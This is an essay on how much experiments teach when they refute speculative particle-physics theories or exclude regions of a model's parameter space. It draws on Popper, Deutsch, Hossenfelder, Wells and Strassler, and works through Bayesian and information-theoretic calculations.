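# What experiments achieve when they refute a speculative theory or narrow the range of consistent models

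## What do physicists mean by refuting a theory, and what is in dispute?

An experiment can refute an idea about nature by showing that every precisely stated version of it conflicts with observation, or it can exclude some versions but not others. Physicists and philosophers of science disagree about how much we learn from either result, especially when the idea was speculative. Some hold that scientists learn mainly by refuting theories. Others hold that refuting a theory nobody had good reason to believe adds almost nothing to knowledge, and that experiments are valuable because they narrow a large set of mathematically consistent possibilities. Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from particle physics, where theorists publish many new theories and experimenters know before they start, as *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes, that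 most searches for new particles will find nothing.

### Theories, models and parameter space

The Standard Model is the accepted theory of the known elementary particles and of all their forces except gravity. Most speculative theories in particle physics add something to it. Suppose a theorist proposes that nature contains one more force, carried by a particle that nobody has yet seen. Here, "theory" means a general idea like this one, which could take many forms. A model is one specific version of the theory, precise enough to yield predictions once someone chooses values for its adjustable numbers.

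Wells (2019), in *Discovery goals and opportunities in high energy physics*, describes a model of this kind with only two such numbers. Its new particle, a Z′ ("Z-prime") boson, interacts with known matter in the same pattern as one of the Standard Model's force carriers. The two free numbers are the particle's mass and its coupling, which is the overall strength of its interactions. Each point on a graph of mass against coupling represents a completely specified Z′, and the whole graph represents the model's parameter space.

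If an experiment collides protons and finds no trace of a Z′, it excludes the part of the graph where the particle is light and strongly coupled, because such a particle would have shown up many times. A very heavy Z′ could still exist, because the collisions may lack the energy to make it, and so could a very weakly coupled one, because the collisions would produce it too rarely. Experimenters therefore report an exclusion limit, a boundary between the excluded and surviving values at a stated level of confidence. More data and better analysis push the boundary outward, but they may never exclude every value. For some models, as *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* points out, the signal could always be smaller than the last experiment could detect.

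Wells distinguishes precisely between excluding and refuting. A theory is empirically adequate if at least one point in its parameter space matches all the measurements at once. If one point does, infinitely many usually do. Even the Standard Model fits the data for any mass of the top quark (the heaviest known particle) within the experimentally allowed range, which was 172.26 ± 0.61 GeV when Wells wrote. Each exclusion removes some of the points that fit, and the theory is refuted when none remain.

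Whether an experiment can ever refute a theory depends on the theory. As the coupling of the Z′ shrinks towards zero, its effects fade until no measurement could distinguish the model from the Standard Model alone. Physicists call this property decoupling, and Wells regards decoupling theories as the most typical ones now under discussion. If the Standard Model is exactly right, no experiment will ever refute a decoupling theory, but measurements can still rule out a theory that does not decouple. Minimal supersymmetry is an intermediate case. Supersymmetry gives every known particle a heavier partner, and making the partners heavier hides most of their effects. In the minimal version, however, the partners' masses also fix the mass of the Higgs boson, which experimenters have measured, so the theory's allowed region does not extend all the way to the Standard Model.

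Public arguments over failed searches often fail to distinguish a general idea from its specific versions. Symmetry's *Falsifiability and physics* draws this distinction for supersymmetry, which may not be falsifiable as a concept, although many specific models of it are. In the same article, the physicist Tracy Slatyer asks people to distinguish dark matter from particular scenarios for what it might be, and concedes that researchers have not always done so.

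### Popper's asymmetry, and what it does not cover

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) gave refutation its central place in the theory of science. His starting point, set out in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, is a fact about logic. The following argument is valid, whatever the theory and whatever the prediction:

1. If the theory is true, then the prediction is true.
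2. The prediction is false.
3. Therefore the theory is false.

Logicians call this form *modus tollens*. If the second line were "The prediction is true" and the conclusion "Therefore the theory is true", the argument would be invalid, because a false theory can yield true predictions. A universal law such as "All ravens are black" therefore can't be proved by any number of black ravens, though a single white one would contradict it. The same holds for laws in physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, for example, states the conservation of energy as "There is no perpetual motion machine", which one working machine would refute.

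Many speculative proposals in particle physics, however, claim that something exists, such as "There is a Z′ boson." One discovery would establish such a claim, but no number of empty searches would contradict it. Popper (1983), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, accepts this and counts purely existential statements as unfalsifiable. They become testable when further detail is added. "There is a Z′ boson with this mass and this coupling" implies that a certain experiment will record a certain excess of events, and that prediction can fail. A physicist can therefore refute only a specific version of an existence claim.

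Popper used the asymmetry to propose a criterion for separating empirical science from everything else. A statement is falsifiable if at least one possible observation report would contradict it, and we can determine this without doing an experiment. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a report of a black swan would contradict it, even if the report is untrue. Einstein's principle that inertial and gravitational mass are proportional is also falsifiable, though it has survived every attempt to refute it. The criterion doesn't measure merit. Bohr's 1913 atomic model is false but still scientific by this standard, and Popper granted that untestable ideas, including early speculation about atoms, had helped science.

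Falsification is the act by which scientists accept that an observation contradicts a theory. Popper held that no disproof of an empirical theory is ever conclusive, a much weaker position than his critics often attribute to him. A defender can always add a rescuing hypothesis, and any prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, for instance about the apparatus. Popper's example of a refutation that was still good enough is that of J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, which spread the positive charge evenly through the atom's volume. Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at very thin gold leaf, and about one in 20,000 bounced back. Thomson's atom could logically have produced that result, but Ernest Rutherford, who had accepted the model, found this about as credible as an artillery shell rebounding from tissue paper. He gave the model up in favour of an atom with a nucleus.

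*Which fine-tuning arguments are fine?* (2009) goes further and claims that unambiguous falsification is impossible in particle physics. It argues that collider data are so complex that experiments can at best make certain predictions hard to sustain. This fairly describes what happens to a theory with a wide parameter space, but it seems too strong for a single point in that space. With enough data, a Z′ boson with a specified mass and coupling can become at least as hard to defend as Thomson's model of the atom was.

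Falsifiability is also an awkward guide to choosing between theories. The Standard Model is the limiting case of any extension that decouples, so an observation that contradicted every version of the extension would also contradict the Standard Model. But many observations could contradict the Standard Model without ruling out the extension. The Standard Model is therefore more falsifiable. *Effective Field Theories and the Role of Consistency in Theory Choice* (2012) reaches the same conclusion and questions how far anyone should rely on falsifiability when choosing between the two.

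### Three meanings of "flawed"

The claim that refuting a flawed theory teaches nothing is ambiguous, because a theory can be flawed in quite different ways.

A theory may contradict itself, for example by yielding probabilities greater than one. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a self-contradictory theory gives experimenters no specific prediction to check. Popper therefore put the test of internal consistency ahead of any comparison with observation. For such theories, the claim of emptiness is true but nearly trivial, because a calculation has already refuted them without an experiment. People can still learn a good deal from the calculation. In *What is this thing called Science?*, the philosopher Alan Chalmers cites Bertrand Russell's demonstration that naive set theory was inconsistent, even though its principles looked almost self-evident.

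A theory may instead be consistent but unmotivated, meaning that nobody has a reason to believe it. The Z′ model above is arguably an example. Wells doubts that it is motivated well enough to belong to what he calls the theory canon. Theories in the canon fit all existing data, and a fair number of experts think they are worth having, usually because they explain something the Standard Model leaves open, such as dark matter. The claim of emptiness is strongest against unmotivated theories, because anyone with the technical skill can write down endless models of this kind, and ruling one out leaves countless others that are nearly identical. The physicists David Deutsch and Sabine Hossenfelder have each defended a version of the claim.

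Chalmers comes close to this position when he writes that the failure of a bold conjecture shows only "that yet another crazy idea has been proved wrong". His example is Kepler's attempt to derive the spacing of the planets from the five regular solids. But he is criticizing boldness, and a bold conjecture can still be well motivated. In the nineteenth century Urbain Leverrier and John Couch Adams made the risky proposal that an unseen planet was causing irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. If Johann Galle had pointed his telescope at the right region and found no planet, astronomers would have learned more than that a crazy idea was wrong, because they would have lost the leading explanation of a real anomaly.

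Finally, a theory may be consistent, well motivated and false. Examples include Thomson's model of the atom and the belief that matter consists of only two elementary particles, the proton and the electron, which Carl Anderson's discovery of the positron in 1932 helped to refute. The claim that refutations are empty is least plausible in these cases, because physicists had been relying on the theory and had to stop. Chalmers himself accepts this for cautious conjectures, since their failure shows that something people took for granted is false.

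Physicists often disagree about which of these descriptions fits a current case. Supersymmetry was attractive partly because partner particles in a certain mass range would explain why the Higgs boson is so light. When Symmetry magazine covered the question, searches at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva had found none in that range. The theorist Howard Baer responded that earlier estimates of the range had been too optimistic and that the theory, properly assessed, was as well motivated as before. A critic who thinks the theory has lost its motivation will value the next null result quite differently from Baer, even though both read the same exclusion limit.

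### Degrees of belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change a person's confidence in a hypothesis. The prior probability is how probable the person judges the hypothesis before a piece of evidence, and the posterior probability is how probable they judge it afterwards. Odds are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule is: posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), where P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence E if the hypothesis H is true. Suppose a search would detect a certain Z′, if it exists, 95 times in 100, and would almost never report one that does not exist. A null result then has a probability of 0.05 if the particle exists and close to 1 if it does not, so it divides the odds by about 20. This lowers a prior of 50% to just under 5%. It also lowers a prior of one in a thousand to about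 one in twenty thousand, but a person with that prior already thought the particle very unlikely, so their opinion hardly changes. Strict refutation is the limiting case in which P(E | H) is zero, which makes the posterior zero whatever the prior was. Popper rejected the idea that evidence makes theories probable, but he used the same theorem to show that if two hypotheses both imply the evidence, the ratio of their probabilities does not change. A null result therefore gives no reason to prefer one surviving model to another that predicted it equally well.

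### The positions

Popper held that we learn chiefly by refuting conjectures. When we find a conjecture false, he wrote, "we shall have learnt much about the truth". In *Realism and the Aim of Science* he lists twenty refutations that led to major theoretical change, from the ancient atomists to the discovery that some processes violate mirror symmetry, or parity. He adds that the refutations only created new problems, which inventive people then had to solve. He also names Copernicus as a probable exception, a great advance that no refutation prompted. A defender of this view therefore has to show, case by case, that a theory's failure created a problem worth solving.

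Those who call refutation empty accept that *modus tollens* is valid, but they object that when everyone expected a theory to fail, its failure changes almost nobody's mind. In Bayesian terms, such a theory had a low prior probability, and the objection weakens as the prior rises.

Another view is that experiments contribute mainly by narrowing the range of consistent models. Wells counts each exclusion of a theory from the canon as a discovery, and argues that such discoveries are guaranteed as long as theorists keep enough theories in the canon and experimenters are able to test them. He adds that a theory must deserve its place there, so physicists who emphasize narrowing, like those who emphasize refutation, still have to decide which theories are well motivated. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar raises a different worry in Scientific American's *Falsification and its discontents* (2014).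 In his own field, molecular modelling, researchers readily adjust a model that fails, and several models can often account for the same data. If particle theorists do the same, they may add candidates as fast as experiments exclude them.

Experiments may also do more than any of these accounts allows. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018) observes that the discovery of the Higgs boson both added a new concept to physics and refuted rival models. Some discoveries were not tests of any theory. Popper classed Wilhelm Röntgen's chance discovery of X-rays as the refutation of an expectation physicists held unconsciously. That reading fits the discovery into his scheme, but the falsity of an unstated assumption seems a small part of what physicists gained in 1895, compared with a new kind of radiation to study.

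## Why might refuting a badly motivated theory teach nothing?

The argument that some refutations teach nothing starts with claims that anyone could test but nobody does. In *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch gives the example of a claim that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Doctors could test this by giving grass to people with colds. As far as Deutsch knows, no one has, and he thinks no one needs to, because the claim doesn't explain how the cure would work. "We rightly presume that it is false," he writes. Infinitely many such claims fit everything people have observed and also make new predictions, so scientists could never test them all. Instead, they test theories that promise to explain things better than current ones do.

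### What makes an explanation bad

Deutsch's example depends on the view that science aims to explain the world, not only to predict it. He asks readers to imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Engineers could describe a spaceship to the oracle and learn that it would explode on take-off, but they would still have to work out why, and how to design a better one. The oracle would remove the need for laboratories, but scientists would still need theories to explain its predictions. On this view, a failed trial of the grass cure would be like one of the oracle's answers, correct but of little help to anyone trying to understand colds.

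In *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*, Deutsch (2016) calls an explanation bad to the extent that it seems not to account for what it is supposed to explain, seems to conflict with good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. The grass cure explains nothing and is easy to adapt. In *Book Review*, an essay on Deutsch's later book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the reviewer asks why the dose should be one kilogram and not two. Nothing in the original claim explains why the amount matters, so if a trial of one kilogram failed, a believer could switch to two. The trial would have refuted the first claim but not the nearly identical one that replaced it.

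According to Deutsch, scientists reject the overwhelming majority of theories this way, without any experiment, even though the theories fit the existing evidence. He doesn't think this proves them false. How good an explanation is depends on what else people know at the time, and a bad explanation can contain more truth than a good one. Rejecting the grass cure untested is therefore tentative.

In the 2016 paper, Deutsch also qualifies the original example, arguing that strictly explanationless predictions cannot exist because a testable theory must at least explain why a given experiment would test it and which other factors could distort the result. Colds usually clear up without treatment, so a doctor who fed grass to every patient would see nearly all of them recover. The doctor needs an untreated group for comparison, and the reason for this comes from medicine, not from the claim about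 grass.

A reader who commented on *Book Review* at the online forum LessWrong objected that our ancestors followed many practices that worked, although they couldn't explain them. Brewers relied on yeast long before anyone knew that it was alive. Sailors reported that citrus fruit cured scurvy more than a century before the naval surgeon James Lind tested it in 1747, and chemists identified vitamin C, which explains the cure, only around 1930. The apparent success of citrus was a good reason for Lind's trial, so evidence, as well as an explanation, can make a claim worth testing. The same commenter asks what evidence there is for the grass cure. Deutsch's example offers no evidence for it, and no explanation of how it would work.

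### Hossenfelder's complaint about particle physics

Sabine Hossenfelder applies a similar standard to her own field. In a 2017 post on her blog, Backreaction, she accuses many physicists of "upside-down Popper", meaning that they treat falsifiability as sufficient for good science when it is only necessary. She recalls a talk in which the physicist Lisa Randall linked the death of the dinosaurs to a disk of dark matter in our galaxy. When someone asked why dark matter should have the interaction this idea requires, Randall answered, in Hossenfelder's paraphrase, that she didn't know, but that people could test it. In a 2019 post, *Just because it's falsifiable doesn't mean it's good science*, Hossenfelder replies to this kind of answer that the prediction that it will rain carrots tomorrow is also falsifiable.

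Carrot rain is easy to dismiss because it conflicts with what we know about carrots. Speculative particles usually don't conflict with known physics, because theorists have learned to make them too heavy or too weakly interacting for existing colliders to find. Hossenfelder estimates that a physicist needs about a decade to learn the techniques. After that, she says, theorists can produce many such theories and choose the details so that experiments in the next five years or so could detect the predicted effect. If the experiments find nothing, theorists adjust the details again.

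She repeated the complaint in the Guardian in September 2022. According to Insectnation's *More heat than light*, a reply by a physicist in the field, she imagined zoologists who make up hybrid animals and plan to travel the world looking for them, then said particle theorists do much the same. Physics World's *Physicists collide over the merits of particle theory* quotes her claim that many particle physicists privately admit they don't believe in the proposed particles. If that is true, a search that finds nothing only confirms what they already thought.

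Hossenfelder's best evidence is how easily theorists produce explanations. In December 2015 the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider reported a slight excess of photon pairs, which might have come from a new particle with a mass of about 750 GeV. Physicists wrote more than 600 papers to explain the excess, according to *Science needs reason to be trusted* (Hossenfelder, 2017). By August 2016 further data had shown that it was a statistical fluctuation. That left all the explanations with nothing to explain, and physicists learned no more than if there had been only one.

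In the same article she accuses physicists in her area of very rarely ruling a model out and instead adjusting it until it agrees with the lack of evidence. She supports this claim less fully, giving no count of how many models theorists have adjusted and how many they have dropped. She also grants, in the 2017 blog post, that changing one's ideas in response to new information is perfectly sound. The fault must therefore lie in the kind of adjustment. A theorist who makes a predicted particle heavier because a search failed to find it keeps the theory compatible with the data but gives nobody a new reason to believe it.

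She writes that a proposed larger successor to the Large Hadron Collider would falsify infinitely many predictions. This is consistent with the earlier charge if predictions fail all the time while the general ideas behind them survive, because theorists replace each failed version with a similar one. She expects the machine to rule out "a few among millions of models" and to bring little progress.

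### The argument as premises and conclusion

Deutsch and Hossenfelder arrive at similar advice from very different philosophies. Deutsch thinks that science aims to explain reality, and he rejects any method that assigns degrees of belief to theories. Hossenfelder thinks that science looks for useful descriptions and is agnostic about what "reality" means. She also reasons about chances: the more alternatives theorists have published, the less likely it is that any particular one is correct. The case for emptiness is strongest if it relies on neither philosophy:

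1. Indefinitely many theories are consistent, fit all existing data and make new predictions that experiments could check.
2. A theory is badly motivated if nobody has a good reason, from evidence or from explanation, to pick it out from the rest.
3. Refuting such a theory overturns nothing that anyone had good reason to believe.
4. Refuting it leaves indefinitely many others, and gives no reason to prefer any of them.
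5. A refutation teaches something only if it overturns a belief that people had good reason to hold, or gives a reason to prefer some of the surviving theories.
6. Therefore, refuting a badly motivated theory teaches nothing.

Neither of them states the argument in this form. Deutsch's remarks about the grass cure concern what we should test, and he doesn't discuss what we would learn if somebody ran the trial anyway. The conclusion follows from his position only if we add the claim about when a refutation teaches something, which is the claim most open to doubt.

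### Are the theories badly motivated?

The physicist who writes Insectnation accepts much of this reasoning but denies that it describes particle physics. Theorists propose most models to solve a problem, and some of the problems are hard to dispute. Neutrinos have mass, but the Standard Model contains no established mechanism to explain it. The universe contains far more matter than antimatter, and the differences between the two that the Standard Model allows are much too small to explain this. Other problems are vaguer, such as why the Standard Model has the components it does, but similar reasoning led physicists to the W, Z and Higgs bosons. The physicist concedes that searching for particles that solve no problem "is not a rational bet", but models with no motivation attract no interest outside the group that proposed them.

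So both sides would reject the zoologists' expedition, but they disagree about whether theorists resemble the zoologists. Hossenfelder has not always stated her side consistently. In 2017 she wrote that established theories could explain all existing observations. In January 2019 she agreed that the Standard Model needs extending, but saw no reason to expect the new effects within reach of the next collider. The later version is harder to answer, because a real problem can motivate a general idea without motivating the specific version that an experiment can refute. For example, physicists can have an excellent reason to think that something gives neutrinos their mass, but no reason to expect it at the energy of any particular machine.

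### Correcting beliefs that people should not have held

In a New Scientist interview quoted by Backreaction, Savas Dimopoulos, one of the founders of supersymmetry, answered the charge that physicists had learned nothing from the Large Hadron Collider's failure to find new particles beyond the Higgs boson. "We did learn something: we learned what is not the case," he said. One could say the same after refuting a prediction of carrot rain. The answer has more force if many people had believed the refuted claim.

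Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that they did. In *Something about England*, his 2022 reply to the Guardian article, he writes that the most influential theorists in the world heavily promoted supersymmetric extensions of the Standard Model before the collider began work. Like Hossenfelder, Woit thought these extensions dubious. But he credits the experimenters with having "blown huge holes in that bandwagon", partly by searching for badly motivated particles, which is what she complains about.

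Woit's reply relies on the difference between what people believe and what they have good reason to believe. If influential physicists expected supersymmetric particles for bad reasons, they still learned from the searches that they were wrong. A defender of the emptiness argument can answer that only reasonable beliefs count. But the argument then describes what scientists would have learned from an experiment if they had judged the theory correctly beforehand, rather than what they did learn.

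However, the searches only partly corrected these beliefs. *Why the foundations of physics have not progressed for 40 years* criticizes the remarkable number of theorists who still would not give up supersymmetric extensions of the Standard Model, which add more than a hundred undetermined parameters. With that many parameters to adjust, believers can accept every null result and keep the general idea.

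Dowsing, the practice of looking for underground water with a stick, shows how little a test may change when opinion has already divided. Norton (2025), a philosopher of science, discusses it in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*. The US Geological Survey had warned in 1917 that dowsing was discredited, and physicists knew of no force that could make it work. It was still testable, and in 1986 a German government ministry funded a trial of 500 dowsers. People then argued fiercely about whether the results favoured dowsing. Norton writes that dowsing has failed repeated tests and that its proponents routinely find excuses. Because sceptics already rejected dowsing and believers didn't accept the refutations, this is about as close as a real case comes to supporting the emptiness argument.

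But Norton also describes a refutation that produced something useful. Advocates of intelligent design had challenged biologists to describe a realistic series of evolutionary steps leading to the rotating motor that drives some bacteria. In 2008 the US National Academy of Sciences did so. Norton thinks intelligent design has no significant evidence behind it, and few biologists would have changed their minds about it. Yet the reply gave readers an account of how a complicated structure could evolve, which is valuable whatever one thinks of intelligent design.

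### How much do infinitely many survivors matter?

The argument also relies on the fact that one refutation leaves indefinitely many theories unrefuted. An exclusion limit on the mass of a Z′ boson, for instance, has infinitely many possible masses on either side of it. Hossenfelder is therefore right that falsifying infinitely many predictions wouldn't show a collider's worth, but her side also can't infer from the infinitely many surviving predictions that the collider would achieve nothing.

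Hossenfelder objects to only some kinds of elimination. In an April 2019 post on Backreaction, she writes that the most useful predictions are those that hold for many models at once. Her example is Bell's inequality, a limit on how strongly measurements on separated particles can agree if each particle carries its own fixed properties and nothing travels between them faster than light. Experiments have violated the limit, and so have ruled out a whole class of models together. She objects when theorists produce large numbers of models that all predict different things, so experimenters have to deal with the models one at a time.

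Theorists can sometimes combine separate models into a class that experimenters can test together. 4 gravitons' *Our Bargain*, a physicist's reply to the "upside-down Popper" post, points out that if theorists are following a recipe, somebody can write it down. A single parameter space then covers models that people used to build by hand, and nobody can publish another variant as new. An exclusion limit in that space applies to all the variants at once, including those nobody has thought of yet. The post admits that the work usually takes too much originality to be reduced to a recipe, so this remedy is only partial. It also defends the remaining models, more modestly, as practice that keeps physicists' skills sharp until there is something better to work on. That may justify paying for the work, but it doesn't make the eventual refutations more informative.

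### Choosing a test and learning from its result

In Nautilus' *The Present Phase of Stagnation in the Foundations of Physics*, Hossenfelder writes that if experiments now find anything new, it will be despite tens of thousands of wrong predictions, not because of them. This leaves room for an experiment to be worth more than the theory used to justify it. Her argument and Deutsch's show that "we can test it" is a poor reason for choosing a theory to test, because infinitely many worthless theories are equally testable. That doesn't mean the result of the test will be worthless.

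On Deutsch's own account, refuting a badly motivated theory might still teach something. If the quality of an explanation depends on what else people know, a theory that looks arbitrary today may look well motivated in twenty years, after some other discovery. Physicists who had already excluded part of its parameter space would then know where not to look. This would be a weak argument for building the next collider, whose cheapest version was estimated at €9 billion in 2019. But the experimenters would have learned something when they set the limit, even if nobody had a use for it at the time.

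## How much does a negative result teach, in numbers?

People can calculate how far an unsuccessful search should change their opinions if they say beforehand how likely they thought it was to succeed. The simplest measure is the change in a theory's probability. Refuting a theory with a probability of 50% lowers that probability by 50 percentage points, while refuting one with a probability of one in a million lowers it by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. This measure describes one theory at a time, but experimenters who look for new particles usually test many versions of a theory together. To compare such searches, they need to know how much they learn from each result about the whole list of possibilities.

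### Information in bits

Information theory measures the information in a result as −log₂ P, where P is the probability that a person gave that result beforehand. A result with a probability of one half carries one bit, a result with a probability of one quarter carries two bits, and a result that was certain carries none. Before an experiment, nobody knows which result will occur, so its expected information is an average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The lecture notes *source coding theory* define entropy as this average:

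H = −Σ P log₂ P

A perfect test gives a positive result if the theory is true and a negative result if it is false. If the theory has prior probability p, a positive result has probability p and a negative result has probability 1 − p, so the test's expected information is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is one bit for a prior of 0.5 and about 0.00002 bits for a prior of one in a million. In the second case, most of the average comes from the small chance of a confirmation, which would provide about 20 bits. The refutation that experimenters will almost certainly get provides about 0.0000014 bits, so the claim that refutation teaches nothing is very nearly right for a single improbable theory.

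Bits measure how far a result narrows the possibilities, not how much the question matters. A coin toss also yields one bit.

### One at a time, or half at a time

Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 equally probable candidate models is right. Identifying it yields about ten bits of information, whichever tests are used. A perfect test of a single candidate yields an average of about 0.011 bits, and experimenters who test the candidates one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. If each test can instead show which half of the remaining candidates contains the right one, it yields one bit, and ten tests are always enough, because ten halvings can narrow up to 1,024 candidates to one.

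The information from individual refutations adds up. *Using Information Entropy To Make Choices / Choose Experiments* (2025) describes a game in which a player looks for a submarine hidden on a grid. If the grid has 16 squares, the first miss gives log₂(16/15), or about 0.09 bits, of information. Later misses give more, because fewer squares remain. After eight misses the total is exactly one bit, the same as for a single sweep that covered half the grid and found nothing.

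This is why an experiment can be nearly worthless as a test of one model but valuable as a test of a region of models. Suppose a theory has a probability of 50%, spread evenly over 500,000 versions. Each version then has a probability of one in a million, and a test that could detect only one of them would yield about 0.00002 bits of information on average. A collider that could detect half of the versions would have a 25% chance of finding the particle and would yield 0.81 bits on average. A single run with no unusual collisions would exclude all 250,000 of those versions.

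If the collider had a 25% chance of finding something and finds nothing, the result provides −log₂(0.75), or about 0.42 bits, of information. That number depends only on how likely the search was to succeed, not on how many models the result excludes. Excluding a million models with a combined probability of 0.1% gives less information than excluding one model with a probability of 10%.

Even an excellent experiment may have a low chance of success. The physicist Matt Strassler discusses LUX, a detector that looked for dark matter particles, in *Why Scientists Can Be Happy Even When They Find Nothing* (2013). LUX could succeed only if dark matter consisted of particles heavier than protons, was spread fairly smoothly through the galaxy, and interacted with ordinary matter at a rate that was not extremely small. If we gave each condition an independent chance of one half, and assumed that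 LUX would succeed if all three held, the chance of a discovery would be one in eight. A null result would then carry only 0.19 bits of information.

These calculations cast doubt on one premise of the emptiness argument, that we learn something from a refutation only if it overturns a belief people had good reason to hold or gives us a reason to prefer some of the surviving theories. Excluding 500 of 1,000 equally probable models does neither, since nobody had good reason to believe any of the 500 and the survivors remain equally probable. Yet the result doubles the probability of each survivor and halves the number of models left to test. Defenders of the argument could amend the premise to refer to the total probability excluded. The argument would then still apply to Hossenfelder's carrot rain, but no longer to every search for models that are individually poorly motivated.

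### Strassler's argument

In November 2012, physicists argued about whether excluding part of a theory's range also gives people a reason to doubt the theory itself. LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, had measured how often a particle called the B_s meson decays into a muon and an antimuon. The Standard Model predicts that roughly one in 300 million will do so, and many versions of supersymmetry predict a different rate. The measured rate agreed with the Standard Model. LHCb's *Supersymmetry Squeezed as LHC Spots Ultra Rare Particle Decay* (2012) called the result "very damaging" to theories like supersymmetry, and the BBC called it a significant blow. LHCb's spokesperson, Pierluigi Campana, was more careful and described supersymmetry as "strongly constrained" but not ruled out, according to Scientific American's *LHC Experiment Yields No Insight into Post-Higgs Physics*.

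Strassler (2012), in *Why Theories Don't Go Into Hospitals*, argues that excluding even a large fraction of a theory's versions doesn't weaken the idea behind them. Either one version agrees with nature or none does, and in both cases experiments will exclude more and more versions as data accumulate. The shrinking number of remaining versions therefore can't show which case is true.

The Higgs boson is Strassler's best example. By 2012 experiments had excluded a Standard Model Higgs across most of its possible mass range, and he remembers people calling this evidence against the Standard Model. Experiments then found the particle in the remaining range. In *"Supersymmetry Dealt a Blow"?* (2012), Strassler compares the search to looking for lost keys, where failing to find them in the kitchen, living room and bedroom "is not evidence ...".

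### The lost keys

A reader who commented on Strassler's argument assigned probabilities to where the keys might be. They could be in the kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom, or they could be lost, each with a probability of 20%. If the owner searches the kitchen and finds nothing, the four remaining possibilities are equally likely, so the probability that the keys are lost rises to 25%. If the owner has searched three rooms without finding them, it is 50%.

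The probability that the keys are in the bathroom has also risen from 20% to 50%. The empty rooms are therefore evidence for the remaining room, and Strassler is right that they don't count against it. But the probability that the keys are anywhere in the house, which corresponds to the theory as a whole, has fallen from 80% to 50%.

Strassler wrongly treats an unsuccessful search as equally likely whether the keys are in the house or lost. The owner might have found them in one of the first three rooms if they were in the house, but was certain to find nothing if they were lost. Finding nothing is therefore more likely if the keys are lost, so it favours that explanation. The same conclusion follows because a person's posterior probability, averaged over the possible results, must equal the prior. Finding the keys in the kitchen would raise the probability that they are in the house to 100%,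 so not finding them there must lower it.

The only exception is a searcher who was certain from the start. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who deduces that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. With each empty bust, he grows more confident that the next one holds the pearl, and he never doubts that it is in one of them. Anyone who started with even a small doubt should become more doubtful after each empty bust.

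Many people reason as Strassler does. Falk and colleagues asked students to imagine looking for a letter that had an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen to one in three, although the chance that it is in the last drawer has risen from 10% to one in three. Sixty-one students each answered two such problems, one about the desk and one about waiting for a bus. In 43 of the 122 answers, they reasoned as though the overall chance stayed the same throughout the search. Falk and colleagues suggest that the students mistook the 80% for a property of the desk, like its colour, when it described how much the searcher knew.

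They then changed the puzzle so that the desk had ten drawers, two of them locked, and the students could picture where the letter might be if it wasn't in the other eight. None of the students given the original puzzle in numerical form had answered it correctly, but 18 of 54 new students solved the revised version.

Strassler gave a related defence in reply to a commenter named Garrett. He said that a falling probability is a fact about a person's beliefs, which have no effect on nature. That is true, but he had also written that the LHCb result was not evidence against supersymmetry, and evidence is what should change people's beliefs.

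### The general formula

The same reasoning gives a formula for any theory with many versions. Let p be the theory's prior probability. Let f be the share of that probability belonging to versions that the search would have detected. Assume that the search never misses a particle in this region and never reports one that isn't there. Then:

1. If the theory is true, the probability of a null result is 1 − f.
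2. If the theory is false, the probability of a null result is 1.
3. The overall probability of a null result is therefore p(1 − f) + (1 − p), which equals 1 − pf.
4. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of the theory is p(1 − f)/(1 − pf).

The null result multiplies the odds on the theory by 1 − f. For a theory with a prior of 0.5, the posterior is 0.09 if the search covered nine-tenths of the theory's probability and 0.47 if it covered one-tenth.

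People who start out confident change their minds slowly. *Bayes' Theorem and the Search for Supersymmetry* (2012) poses a puzzle in which a friend says there is a pea under one of three cups. You think there is a 90% chance that your friend is right, then you look under two of the cups and find nothing. The formula, with f equal to two-thirds, gives a 75% chance that the pea is under the last cup. A sceptic who began at 1% would end at about a third of 1%.

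Bayes' rule also divides the probability of each surviving version by 1 − pf, because each predicted the null result with certainty. With p at 0.5 and f at 0.9, each survivor becomes about 1.8 times as probable as before, and so does the hypothesis that the theory is false. If one survivor was three times as probable as another before the search, it still is afterwards. With real limits, this is only approximately true, because a version just outside the excluded region may have predicted one or two events, and the null result counts slightly against it.

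The collider described earlier could detect half the versions of a theory that has even odds of being true. Of the 0.81 bits of information it is expected to provide, 0.31 bits concern whether the theory is true, and the other 0.5 bits concern which version is right if it is. Physicists who value experiments for narrowing the range of models are therefore counting real information that they would miss if they tracked only the theory's probability.

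### How probability is spread over the versions

Strassler anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that physicists could call a theory less likely after excluding its more likely versions, but that they usually don't know which versions those are. He thinks the right version need not be the simplest, the most symmetric, or the one that best solves the problem the theory's inventors had in mind. He cites the history of the Standard Model and recalls that its present version wasn't considered likely when he began graduate school in 1988.

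This doesn't save his original argument, because not knowing f is different from knowing that f is zero. The commenter who assigned probabilities in the keys example also considered an owner who can't assign a probability to any room but thinks each has some chance of containing the keys. That owner should still become less hopeful with every empty room, though nobody can say by how much.

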